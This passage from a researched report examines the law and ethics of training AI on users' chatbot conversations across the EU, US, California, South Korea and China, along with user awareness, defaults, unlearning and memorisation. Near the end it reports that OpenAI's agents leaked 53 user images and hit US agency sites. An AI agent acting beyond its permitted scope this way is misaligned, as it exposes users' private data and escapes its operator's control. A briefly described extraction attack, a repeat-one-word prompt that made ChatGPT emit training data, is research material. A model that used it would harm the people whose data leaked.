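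The court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no milder method would work as well, and that users could protect themselves by objecting or by making their posts private. Meta had also promised to remove details such as names and email addresses. The judges reasoned that users had made the sensitive data in their own posts public. They held that the Article 9 ban would apply to sensitive data about other people only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove it.

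The ruling gives chatbot companies only limited support. It came from emergency proceedings, in which judges examine a case only briefly, and much of it depends on the posts being public. The woman with the broken boiler published nothing, so the argument about users' own sensitive data doesn't apply to her, and she can't make a chat more private than it already is. The reasoning that best applies to chats is that training needs a lot of data and that an easy way to object counts in the company's favour.

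Italy had acted against OpenAI much earlier. Its regulator, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023, and OpenAI introduced its setting that lets users refuse training that April. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data before identifying a legal ground, had told people too little, had failed to report a data breach and had no proper age checks. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly twenty times its Italian revenue for the period.

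In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI. Even if the fine had survived, it would not have settled whether legitimate interest can cover users' chats, because the Garante's objection was that OpenAI had not chosen a legal ground in time.

### Article 88bis

EU governments now want the GDPR to specify when companies may use personal data for AI. The European Commission proposed this on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Its new Article 88c said that companies may use personal data to develop and run AI "for legitimate interests", "where appropriate", according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026). This would not apply where another law explicitly requires consent.

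The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, at first rejected the AI clause. The national regulators had also seen no need for it in their joint opinion of February 2026. The Council's mid-April draft still took "an explicit stance against" the clause, Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A May draft restored a softer version in its explanatory notes, and a June draft won too little support to go ahead, according to Tar (2026) in *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*. Ireland then took over the chair, and on 21 October the governments agreed on a text that includes the clause, renumbered Article 88bis.

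According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run an AI system without asking for consent, but it must still weigh its interest against users'. Safeguards and the Article 21 right to object apply to any use of personal data for AI, whichever legal ground the company chooses. The Commission's version of these rules had gone further by making the right to object unconditional, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

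The Council would also relax the ban on sensitive data. A company could have such data in its training set if it hadn't set out to collect it. Once the company found the data, it would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

Under the May draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), this exception would not cover sensitive data "collected through prompts" while a system is in use, which includes what users type to a chatbot. If the final law keeps that limit, a company will still need explicit consent or another exception to train on the mention of asthma. If the limit is dropped, companies can argue that sensitive details in chats are incidental because nobody designed the chatbot to collect them. A company that knows how many people ask chatbots about their health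 would have trouble making that argument honestly.

Otherwise the change is smaller than it sounds, because companies already rely on legitimate interest. When the Council was considering dropping the clause, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* noted that this would preserve the status quo. The new article would mainly settle whether training can ever be a legitimate interest, and people could still dispute whether a particular company has weighed users' interests properly.

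### noyb's objections

noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, sees a much bigger change. In noyb's *AI* (2026), it calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". Its main objection is that the text would make AI companies' interests prevail almost automatically, where today they have to justify each use. It adds that the clause would cover old data, including chats that people typed long before anyone thought of training on them, and people who have never used an AI product. And it dismisses the references to safeguards and the right to object, because those duties exist already.

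The last point is correct, and it weakens the Council's defence of its text. The first is overstated, because the balancing test survives in Cornelißen's reading and the GDPR's other duties, such as collecting no more data than necessary, still apply. But noyb may be right about how the test would work in practice. A regulator who wanted to stop a company would have to argue against an article that names AI training as a proper use of this legal ground. The Irish commission and the Cologne court already lean towards accepting training, and the new article would encourage other regulators and courts to do the same.

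Supporters want to help European AI companies, but Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that the AI clauses add legal uncertainty, which large foreign companies can cope with and small European ones can't. When the training data is conversations, the companies that already have the users benefit, and the most widely used chatbots are American.

### Germany's vote and the next steps

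noyb writes that the Council acted with Germany's support, but Germany voted against the text, together with Austria and Estonia, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Both accounts contain some truth. Germany was not defending users against AI training. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, describes it as the state pushing hardest for looser rules. It had held up an earlier vote and proposed exempting some companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR altogether. Its complaints about the final text included the rules on cookie banners, the protection of trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. noyb is therefore right about what Germany wants and wrong about how it voted.

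Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia opposed the AI clause itself. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data. The other three objected that the GDPR has never singled out one technology.

Article 88bis is still a proposal, not law. Kitson (2026) described it that way on 26 November in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Its negotiators can then start talks with the Council and the Commission, and Parliament and the Council must both approve the result.

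Parliament's two lead negotiators, who had more than 1,500 amendments to work through in October, disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says she will accept no compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants to allow wider use of data. Salla has also suggested including European data in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies would at least have to pay for it. This is one of the few official proposals for payment, though she did not suggest giving the money to users.

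### American promises

The United States has no federal counterpart to the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so its power over AI training depends largely on what a company has told its customers.

In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies against quietly changing their terms. If a company promised not to train on users' data and then changes its policy to allow it, it may break the law by applying the new policy to data it already holds or by announcing the change only through an edit to the document. The staff cited older cases, including one from 2004 in which the FTC charged Gateway Learning, which sold a children's reading course, with renting out customers' details after promising not to and then revising its policy to permit it.

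Anthropic's 2025 change avoided most of this because the company told existing users directly and mostly left old chats out of training. The FTC might still take an interest in the preset switch, because it has often criticised designs that steer people towards a choice. But a company that has said from the start that it trains on chats doesn't break a promise by doing so.

The FTC's strongest remedy is an order to delete models along with the data. The deleted facial recognition models mentioned earlier belonged to Everalbum, a photo storage app. It had told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most of them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to delete models built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

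Two cases from 2023 are closer to chatbots. Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, let staff and contractors watch customers' videos and used the recordings to train its software. Its terms mentioned "product improvement", but the FTC did not accept that as consent. Ring had to pay $5.8 million and delete the videos its staff had wrongly reviewed, along with any models derived from them. Amazon itself paid $25 million for breaking a children's privacy law by keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant, partly to improve speech recognition.

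The Ring case suggests that a company takes a legal risk if it mentions training only deep in its terms. Still, all these companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC's reasoning was sound. The FTC's willingness to enforce also changes with its leadership. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, saying the order burdened innovation. Users can't sue under the FTC Act themselves.

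In 2024, U.S. Senators Peter Welch and Ben Ray Luján proposed an opt-in rule, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In July 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require companies to get express consent before training on personal data or copyrighted work, and would let people sue. It will also lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

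### California's privacy act and its wiretap law

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the best-known state privacy law, gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data and to stop a company from selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. It gives no general right to stop a company from training its own models on data it collected itself. The company must say what it will use the data for, and its uses must be proportionate and fit what consumers would reasonably expect. It needs consent for any purpose outside those limits.

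This makes California's rule similar to the European balancing test, but weaker. A user who saw a training notice when she signed up would have trouble arguing that training surprised her. A 2024 amendment clarifies that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it, so the law's rights may apply to models as well as chat logs. Since January 2026, another state law has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Individuals can sue under the privacy act only over certain data breaches, and the authorities enforce the rest of the act.

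Users can sue over wiretapping. A 1967 California law forbids outsiders from listening in on a conversation without everyone's consent, and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Many companies hire an AI provider to handle customers' calls or chats. A customer may have a claim if the provider counts as a separate party, but not if it is merely the company's tool, like a tape recorder, because then no outsider has listened in.

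Some judges treat an AI provider as separate from its client if the provider is able to use the conversation for its own ends. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers who had phoned companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued over Google's call-centre AI, alleging that Google could use their calls to improve its models. Google replied that its contracts restricted this, but in February 2025 a federal judge let the case go ahead because the ability was enough. In August 2025 another judge allowed a similar claim against ConverseNow, whose AI takes telephone orders for Domino's Pizza. Other judges look for actual use and treat a provider that only works for its client as part of the client.

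Under the ability test, a promise not to train may not protect a provider. That seems harsh, but the test suits the customer's position, since she can't see what happens to the recording. It offers little to someone who uses ChatGPT directly, because OpenAI is then a party to the conversation and can't wiretap its own conversation. A user may therefore have a $5,000 claim if she types something to a shop's chatbot, but no claim if she types the same words to the company that built it.

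### Scatter Lab

South Korea has the clearest case of a company punished for training a chatbot on private conversations. Scatter Lab, a Seoul company, ran an app called Science of Love that analyzed the feelings of a user's partner or love interest. Users uploaded their chats with that person from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app.

In December 2020 Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people talked to it within weeks. It made hostile remarks about gay and disabled people, and users noticed that it sometimes produced what looked like real names and addresses. The company withdrew it in January 2021 and promised to destroy the model.

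South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had trained its chatbot Iruda on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users of the company's apps, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Iruda replied by picking from about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written, so names could appear in its replies, and some users were in effect reading strangers' romantic messages.

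Scatter Lab argued that its users had agreed because anyone who logged in accepted a privacy policy that listed developing new services among its purposes. The commission rejected this in April 2021, reasoning that people who upload messages to have a relationship analysed could not expect them to turn up in an unrelated chatbot. It also found that the company had collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent, had used data about people's sex lives without separate permission, and had posted sample conversations on the code-sharing site GitHub with some names still in them. It fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

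Users also sued. In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered the company to pay dozens of them between 100,000 and 400,000 won each, roughly $75 to $300. Users received the most if the company had misused both their ordinary and their sensitive data. This is a rare example of users getting money because a company trained a chatbot on their conversations, but the court compensated them for a breach of privacy and did not set a price on the data. In America, claims for unpaid labour have been less successful, as the previous section described.

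The Scatter Lab case shows the risk of stating purposes vaguely, but it doesn't ban training by default. Scatter Lab took messages from one product and used them in a very different one, whereas ChatGPT's users can more easily expect their chats to improve ChatGPT. The Korean commission has been more lenient about that kind of training. When it examined the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, it criticised the company for giving users no way to keep their prompts out of training, and it accepted the opt-out that DeepSeek then added.

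Each KakaoTalk conversation also included messages from a second person, who had usually never installed the app it was uploaded to. Companies that train on uploaded messages still have no good way to get consent from these people.

### China

On paper, China's law is stricter than Europe's. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, does not recognize legitimate interest as a ground for processing personal information. A company will generally need consent to train on identifiable chats, because the law's other grounds, such as necessity for a contract, fit training poorly. The national rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, restate that training on personal information requires consent or another lawful ground. They also forbid chatbot providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping inputs that reveal who a user is.

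In practice, China's system looks more like an opt-out. Under technical requirements from February 2024, which companies use to pass the government's security assessment, providers must give users a way to turn off training on what they type. If the setting is in a menu, it must be within four clicks of the main screen. Providers must also clearly tell users that their input is collected and how to stop this. No American or EU rule is as concrete, and the four-click limit would be easy to copy. The requirements also suggest that Chinese regulators accept agreement to a service's terms, plus a visible switch, as consent for ordinary chats.

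Chatbots that imitate a human companion face a tougher rule. Measures that took effect on 15 July 2026 require providers to get separate consent before training on users' interactions, at least for sensitive personal information. Separate consent means the user agrees specifically to that use, rather than accepting it as part of the general terms. A December 2025 draft would have required this consent for training on any user interactions. The measures cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, so they don't apply to an ordinary work assistant.

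There is good reason to treat companion chatbots separately from other AI tools. People tell a companion things they wouldn't include when asking a chatbot to write a letter, and the company designs the companion to encourage this. American and European rules on training don't make this distinction, so Meta's AI characters and a coding tool start from the same default.

### The rules side by side

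The table gives the position for an adult's private chats in December 2026, with the Council's proposal in a separate row.

| Legal system | May a company train without asking? | Main exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, current law | Usually, if it passes the three-step test and lets users object | Sensitive data needs explicit consent or another Article 9 exception | Fines up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; deletion of data or models; damages |
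| EU, Council's Article 88bis (not law) | Yes, subject to the balancing test, safeguards and the right to object | Sensitive data allowed only if incidental; laws that require consent | As under current law |
| US, federal | Yes, if it keeps its promises and does not mislead users | Children under 13; stricter rules for some sectors, such as health care | FTC orders, including deletion of models; no suit by users under the FTC's statute |
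| California | Yes, if it discloses the purpose and users could reasonably expect it | Consent for unexpected uses; wiretap law where an outside provider handles the chat | State penalties; $5,000 per violation for wiretapping |
| South Korea | Sometimes, to improve the same service with an opt-out | Consent for an unrelated product; separate consent for sensitive data | Fines; damages, as in the Scatter Lab case |
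| China | In principle no, though regulators accept an opt-out switch for ordinary chats | Separate consent for sensitive data, including in companion chats | Fines; suspension of the service; damages |

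## Whether users know, choose and can withdraw

Under an opt-out rule, a company assumes that users who leave the training setting unchanged don't object. Some may not, but others may never have heard of the setting or may have decided that resisting was pointless. Leaving it unchanged expresses a choice only if users knew that their chats could train models and that they could refuse, and if they would have given the same answer had the company required one. Even then, the choice is worth less if they can't reverse it once their conversations have gone into training.

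### What users know

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, recruited 3,270 adults who closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed answers from 906 who used a chatbot at least once a week. In June and July 2024, they asked whether the company behind the chatbot used people's inputs to build a new version that gave better responses. About 36% said yes, 10% said no and 54% didn't know. When asked whether people could opt out of this, 14% said yes, 9% said no and 77% didn't know.

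Some of the people who said the company didn't use their inputs may have been right, since two-thirds of the sample used chatbots at work and business accounts are exempt from training by default. But 93% used ChatGPT, which trained on personal accounts by default. Only one user in seven knew they could refuse, so most of the others can't have chosen to leave the setting alone.

Awareness may have grown since then, but probably not by much. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo offers a private alternative to the big chatbots, so it benefits from bad news about them, and its sample includes people who don't use AI. But the survey could also understate how many people don't know, because those who are unsure whether they knew may say yes to avoid looking ignorant.

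Users who know about training often misunderstand it. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports on interviews with 19 chatbot users, 14 of whom hadn't heard of ChatGPT's opt-out. Eight thought the company used their messages only to judge whether an answer had been good. One of them couldn't see how a zip code in her prompt could affect later answers. Two others believed their messages improved only their own copy of the chatbot.

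The interviewers also watched people look for the opt-out. All but one found a switch that turned off both training and chat history, and several said they didn't want to lose their history. Nobody found the form that let users refuse training and keep their history. OpenAI has since separated the two settings.

Even users who read a chatbot's terms may not learn of every exception to its opt-out. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) compared the terms of six chatbots and found that only Claude's allowed data to be used after a user opts out. But OpenAI also makes an exception, for conversations that users rate, which it discloses in its help pages rather than in ChatGPT's terms.

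### What users approve of

The privacy group noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany about the company's plan to train AI on their personal data. According to noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), 73% had heard of the plan and 7% wanted Meta to use their data this way. The share who wanted this was 10% among men and 4% among women.

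Asking whether people "want" a company to use their data sets a high bar, because few people do, and those who don't may still put up with it. noyb was also considering a class action against Meta at the time, and the survey was about years of social media activity, not chats with an assistant. The survey's estimate that more than 68 million people never heard of the change is even weaker, because it extends German answers to the whole EU.

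The survey's findings on notice are harder to dismiss. Meta had told users about the plan in its apps and by email, but only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered hearing from Meta at all. More may have read the notices and forgotten them. Still, many of those who had heard of the plan must have learned of it from a source other than Meta, such as the news, which wouldn't cover a smaller company's change of terms.

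DuckDuckGo's survey used a milder question and drew a milder response. In it, 58% were uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations, including 30% who were very uncomfortable. About four in ten were comfortable, neutral or undecided. Neither the 7% nor the 58% measures the share of chatbot users who would refuse, because neither survey offered them that choice.

People also keep using chatbots that they don't trust to keep their chats private. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they disagreed that their chats would stay private. The interviews in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* suggest that continued use doesn't necessarily mean people accept the terms. Nine of the 19 people interviewed justified sharing personal details partly on the grounds that their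 data was already everywhere, and two said of privacy and usefulness that "you can't have it both ways".

Many of those interviewed were happy for their conversations to help improve the system, and most stayed unconcerned after the interviewers explained that models can memorise what people type. Others expected no harm but wanted the opt-out for peace of mind. One ChatGPT Plus subscriber thought his payments should already have exempted his conversations from training.

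### What defaults do

Experiments can separate the effect of a default from people's preferences. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people who had finished an online survey whether the researchers could notify them about more health surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to say yes, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to say no, so the default determined the answer for about half of them.

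Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested cookie banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Small changes to a banner's position, choices and preselected boxes strongly affected what people did. More visitors accepted tracking when the banner offered a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each company or category separately. The researchers estimated that if banners preselected nothing and asked about each purpose, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to cookies from outside companies.

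That doesn't mean that 99.9% object, because many visitors never touched the banner. Silence is as ambiguous under an opt-in rule as under an opt-out rule, and a company that counted it as refusal would be making the same mistake as one that counted it as consent.

Apple's tracking prompt avoids some of this ambiguity because it makes people answer. Since April 2021, an iPhone app that wants to track someone across other companies' apps and websites has had to show a prompt with two buttons and nothing preselected. A year later, the analytics company Flurry estimated that about 25% of people worldwide allowed tracking, while AppsFlyer, which measures advertising, estimated about 46%. The estimates differ partly because the two companies measure different apps and count users differently. Both are far higher than the agreement Utz and colleagues expected from the strictest banners, and far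 lower than a preset yes usually gets. The wording also matters. Apple's prompt asks whether an app may "track" you, while ChatGPT's setting is presented as a way to improve the model for everyone.

A default can strongly affect what people choose and still match what most would choose without it. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. When the state assumed they weren't donors, 42% chose to donate, compared with 82% who remained donors when it assumed they were. When people had to choose with no preset answer, 79% said yes, so the opt-out default came close to what people picked for themselves. No comparable test exists for chatbot training. Anthropic came close in 2025 when it made existing users decide, but it had preset the switch to "On".

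Website owners can ask AI developers not to train on their pages, usually through robots.txt, a file of instructions for programs that collect web pages. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026. The share refusing training ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic, and depended heavily on which companies' software ran the sites.

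| Company | What happens if the owner does nothing | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | Site refuses | 95% |
| Shoptet (Czech online shops) | Site refuses | 60% |
| Cloudflare | Site doesn't refuse | 0.3–2.1%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace | Site doesn't refuse | 0.2% |

Archived copies show that the refusal appeared on 23 of 25 sampled Shoptet shops between August and September 2026, probably in a single software release. Defaults like this one account for 78% of the refusals on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak list, but only 15–20% in the other three countries, where many owners had a file of their own. The Slovak figure falls to 30% in a random sample of registered domains, because Lawenda's main lists leave out many sites that block the crawler used to compile them.

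This was an observational study, and a shopkeeper who picks Shoptet may differ from a photographer who picks Squarespace, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 60% and 0.2%.

Here the default is refusal. If ChatGPT users haven't really consented, then by the same reasoning most of these Czech shopkeepers haven't really refused. A default of refusal may still be better, because its mistakes are easier to correct. A company that wrongly leaves someone out can ask again next year, but one that wrongly includes someone may find it very hard to remove their data.

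### The missing opt-out rate

No chatbot company appears to have published the share of its users who turn training off. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all count them. The number would be useful, though a low one would show less than it seems to. Let $k$ be the share of users who know about the setting, $q$ the share of those who would rather refuse, and $a$ the share of those who get around to doing it. The opt-out rate is then

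$$o = k \times q \times a.$$

In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 14% of users knew they could refuse. Suppose, using two invented figures, that half of those users would rather refuse and that 60% of that half do so. The opt-out rate would be about 4%, and the company could announce that 96% of its users were content. But if the users who don't know about the setting feel the same way as those who do, half of all users would refuse if asked.

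A high opt-out rate would be better evidence of what users want than a low one, since people rarely look for a setting unless they care about it. To interpret a low rate, a company could plainly ask a few thousand randomly chosen users whether it may train on their conversations, with no answer preselected, and compare their replies with everyone else's settings. Chatbot companies routinely run similar tests for less important decisions.

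### What people type

How much notice, choice and withdrawal matter depends on what the conversations contain. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied the WildChat logs in *Trust No Bot*. In a sample of 5,000 English conversations, a commercial detection tool found personal information in more than 70% of queries. Almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject that such tools don't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Personal details also turned up in routine tasks, including 48% of translations.

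The 70% figure overestimates real disclosures. The tool counted names in stories, which may belong to invented characters, and misclassified pieces of computer code as web addresses. WildChat may also have attracted people who wanted to try things they wouldn't do on their own accounts. On the other hand, the WildChat team had already run a filter to remove personal information before Mireshghallah and colleagues ran their tool, which found details the filter had missed, including a real passport number. Neither the filter nor the tool was built to detect a man describing his drug habit without giving his name.

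Some users filter what they tell chatbots. Of Grosse and Ebert's respondents who used chatbots in their free time, 37% said they never entered sensitive information and 13% always edited it out, but 26% never edited anything. People are also poor judges of what counts as sensitive. Someone who asks what to do about their depression may not think of the question as health data. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from friends, family, colleagues or a doctor.

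### After a change of mind

Suppose the woman with the broken boiler leaves the training setting on, reads about it months later, then switches it off and deletes the conversation containing the letter. How much she can still undo depends on how far the conversation has moved through the training process. The table combines OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules.

| Where the conversation is | Effect of deleting it | Effect of turning training off |
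|---|---|---|
| Only in her chat history | The company normally erases it within 30 days | Anthropic leaves it out of future training; OpenAI protects only new conversations |
| In a de-identified training set | The copy can remain | Helps only if the company excludes old chats and can still tell which copy is hers |
| In a training run under way | None | None |
| In a finished model | None | None, though the next model may leave it out |
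| In new training data made from it | Usually none | Usually none |

OpenAI applies the ChatGPT training opt-out only to new conversations. A user who wants to keep old ones out of training also has to delete them before the company makes a de-identified copy, and the interface doesn't show when that happens.

If Meta's developers have had a model write new training answers to a user's message, those answers can stay after she deletes the message. A reward model that learned from her choice between two drafts also continues to score answers to other people's prompts. Her choice has a tiny effect on those scores, but nobody could trace and remove it.

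*Position* (2025) gives other examples of limits on withdrawal. Users of Grok can turn training off, but they can't remove from its models data that the company has already processed. The paper also argues that a court order in the *New York Times*'s copyright case undermined users' opt-outs by making OpenAI preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. This is a little overstated, because the order required OpenAI to store the chats but didn't require it to train on them, and it stopped covering new chats in September 2025. Still, for several months, pressing "delete" did not remove users' chats from OpenAI's storage.

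### Retraining and unlearning

A company can fully remove one person's data from a finished model by retraining it from scratch without that data, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million.

Removing alignment data can take less computing than removing pre-training data, because developers can return to a saved copy of the model from the end of pre-training and redo only the later stages. For the largest InstructGPT model, Ouyang and colleagues reported that those stages used less than 2% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3. Companies now use much more computing for reinforcement learning, so this approach saves less than it did.

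Even cheap retraining can't keep up with individual requests. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 700 million users withdrew each month, OpenAI would receive 700,000 requests a month. It could instead apply them all when it trains the next model, which is roughly what Anthropic promises. That is a reasonable compromise when new models come out every few months, provided that the company trains each one from scratch on data without the withdrawn chats. If it builds the next model on the old model's weights, or trains it on the old model's answers, some of the withdrawn chats' influence carries over.

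Researchers have looked for ways to avoid retraining everything. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing the data into $S$ separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. To forget one person, the developers retrain only the model that saw her data. With 20 parts, that is a twentieth of the work. The saving shrinks quickly as requests arrive. If $n$ people withdraw and their data is spread at random, the expected number of models to retrain is

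$$S\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{n}\right].$$

If the training data is split into 20 parts and a separate model is trained on each, 20 deletion requests spread at random would require retraining about 13 of the models, and 100 requests would require retraining nearly all of them. Twenty small models, each trained on a twentieth of the data, also tend to make a worse chatbot than one large model trained on all of it.

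The alternative is approximate unlearning, which changes the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a piece of text more probable. One common method instead adjusts them to make the text to be forgotten less probable, while training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities.

Researchers can state what success would mean quite precisely. Training involves chance, so a method produces a range of possible models, some more likely than others. Unlearning succeeds to within $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $T$ of possible models,

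$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{\Pr(\text{unlearned model in } T)}{\Pr(\text{retrained model in } T)} \le e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, nobody could tell the unlearned model from one that the company had retrained without her data. If it is 0.1, the two probabilities are always within about 10% of each other. Researchers can prove such guarantees for some simple models, but for large language models they mostly have to test for signs that the model retains the text, and those tests can miss some of what it retains.

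A test of whether a model has forgotten data can miss knowledge that remains if it checks only the model as the developers left it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of compressing an unlearned model by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to make models cheaper to run. Models unlearned with methods designed to protect their other abilities kept about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding the weights can wipe out the change.

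Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They argue that removing information from a model's weights is different from suppressing it in the model's answers, and that neither guarantees the other. A filter that stops a chatbot from printing the woman's name doesn't remove what the model learned. Even if the company removed her conversation perfectly, the model might still produce the same facts, because her sister had also asked about the boiler and the asthma, or because the model could infer them from other text.

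The second half of that argument matters less for withdrawal than for secrecy, because the woman asked the company to stop using her own conversation and has no right to make it forget her sister's. But the first half applies to her directly. If the company responds to her opt-out by filtering the model's answers, it hasn't withdrawn her data, even if no user ever sees the difference.

### What a model can repeat

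Withdrawing a conversation from a finished model matters most if the model might repeat what a user typed. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) tested for this kind of repetition by giving models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checking whether they continued it word for word. By this measure, GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models memorised more, and all the models were more likely to reproduce passages that appeared many times in the data.

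Aligning a model to be an assistant doesn't erase what it memorised. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began to output passages from its training data instead, and the researchers extracted more than 10,000 of them with about $200 worth of queries.

Most of that was web text, which developers use in pre-training and which often appears in many copies. The letter to the landlord exists once, and companies such as Meta remove near-duplicates before training. The risk of memorisation also depends on the stage at which a chat enters training. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* that a model was much less likely to memorise data from the reward model and reinforcement learning stages than data it learned to imitate directly. So if the company uses only her request, as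 a prompt for reinforcement learning, a later model is unlikely to recite it. If an annotator polishes the finished letter and adds it to the example answers, the risk is greater, though probably still small.

For most users, the traces left in a model's weights are the least worrying part of a failed withdrawal. Stored copies are more worrying because they contain users' actual words and pictures, and people or software can open them.

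### Fifty-three images

In a leak disclosed in September 2026, OpenAI's agents posted ChatGPT users' images online. The images came from stored data. OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*.

Journalists described the same users and the same setting in two ways. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reported that the users "had agreed" to training, while Mills wrote that they had not opted out. Mills's wording is safer because few users know about the setting.

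OpenAI had de-identified the images before using them in training. According to Constantin, the company said it therefore could not link them to user accounts. This protects users if someone steals the training data and tries to identify them, but it also means OpenAI could not notify the people whose images had leaked.

Suppose the woman with the boiler had uploaded a photograph of the damp wall, with her daughter at the edge of the frame. She might have read about the leak in the news, but she couldn't have found out whether her picture was among the 53. If she had asked OpenAI to delete it from its training data, the company couldn't have used her account to find it.

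A stranger might still recognise the girl. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the process may not remove everything that identifies a person. Companies can do more to remove identifying details from images than from text. Microsoft's privacy documents, which King and colleagues examined, describe removing metadata from images and blurring faces before training. But blurring would make it harder to find the owner afterwards.

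European law recognises this conflict and mostly resolves it in the company's favour. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company that can show it is unable to identify someone in its data doesn't have to collect extra information to honour a request for access or deletion. The person regains those rights if she supplies details that identify her data. For an image, she could send her own copy for the company to compare. That would at least let people make requests after a leak, though they would have to give the picture to the same company again.

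Medical researchers often handle the same conflict by replacing a patient's name with a code and locking the key away. A chatbot company that did this could warn people after a leak and remove their chats from later training, but the data would no longer be anonymous, since anyone who obtained the key could match the codes to names. The company could instead attach a random code to each de-identified chat and store the only other copy of the code on the user's device. The user could withdraw the chat by sending in the code, and her app could check a public list of codes after a leak. She would lose the code if she lost the device.

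## What a conversation is worth

People can measure the value of a chatbot conversation in three ways. The first is what a company offers today for permission to use someone's data. The second is replacement cost, which is what the company would have to pay annotators to produce similar data. The third is marginal contribution, which is how much a model improves because one more person shared. The same conversation can be worth several dollars by one measure and less than a cent by another, so the claim that users are underpaid depends on which measure is used.

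### What companies offer

People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini at home get no payment for leaving training switched on. Companies offer compensation mainly to developers and organisations, whose data they generally use only with permission.

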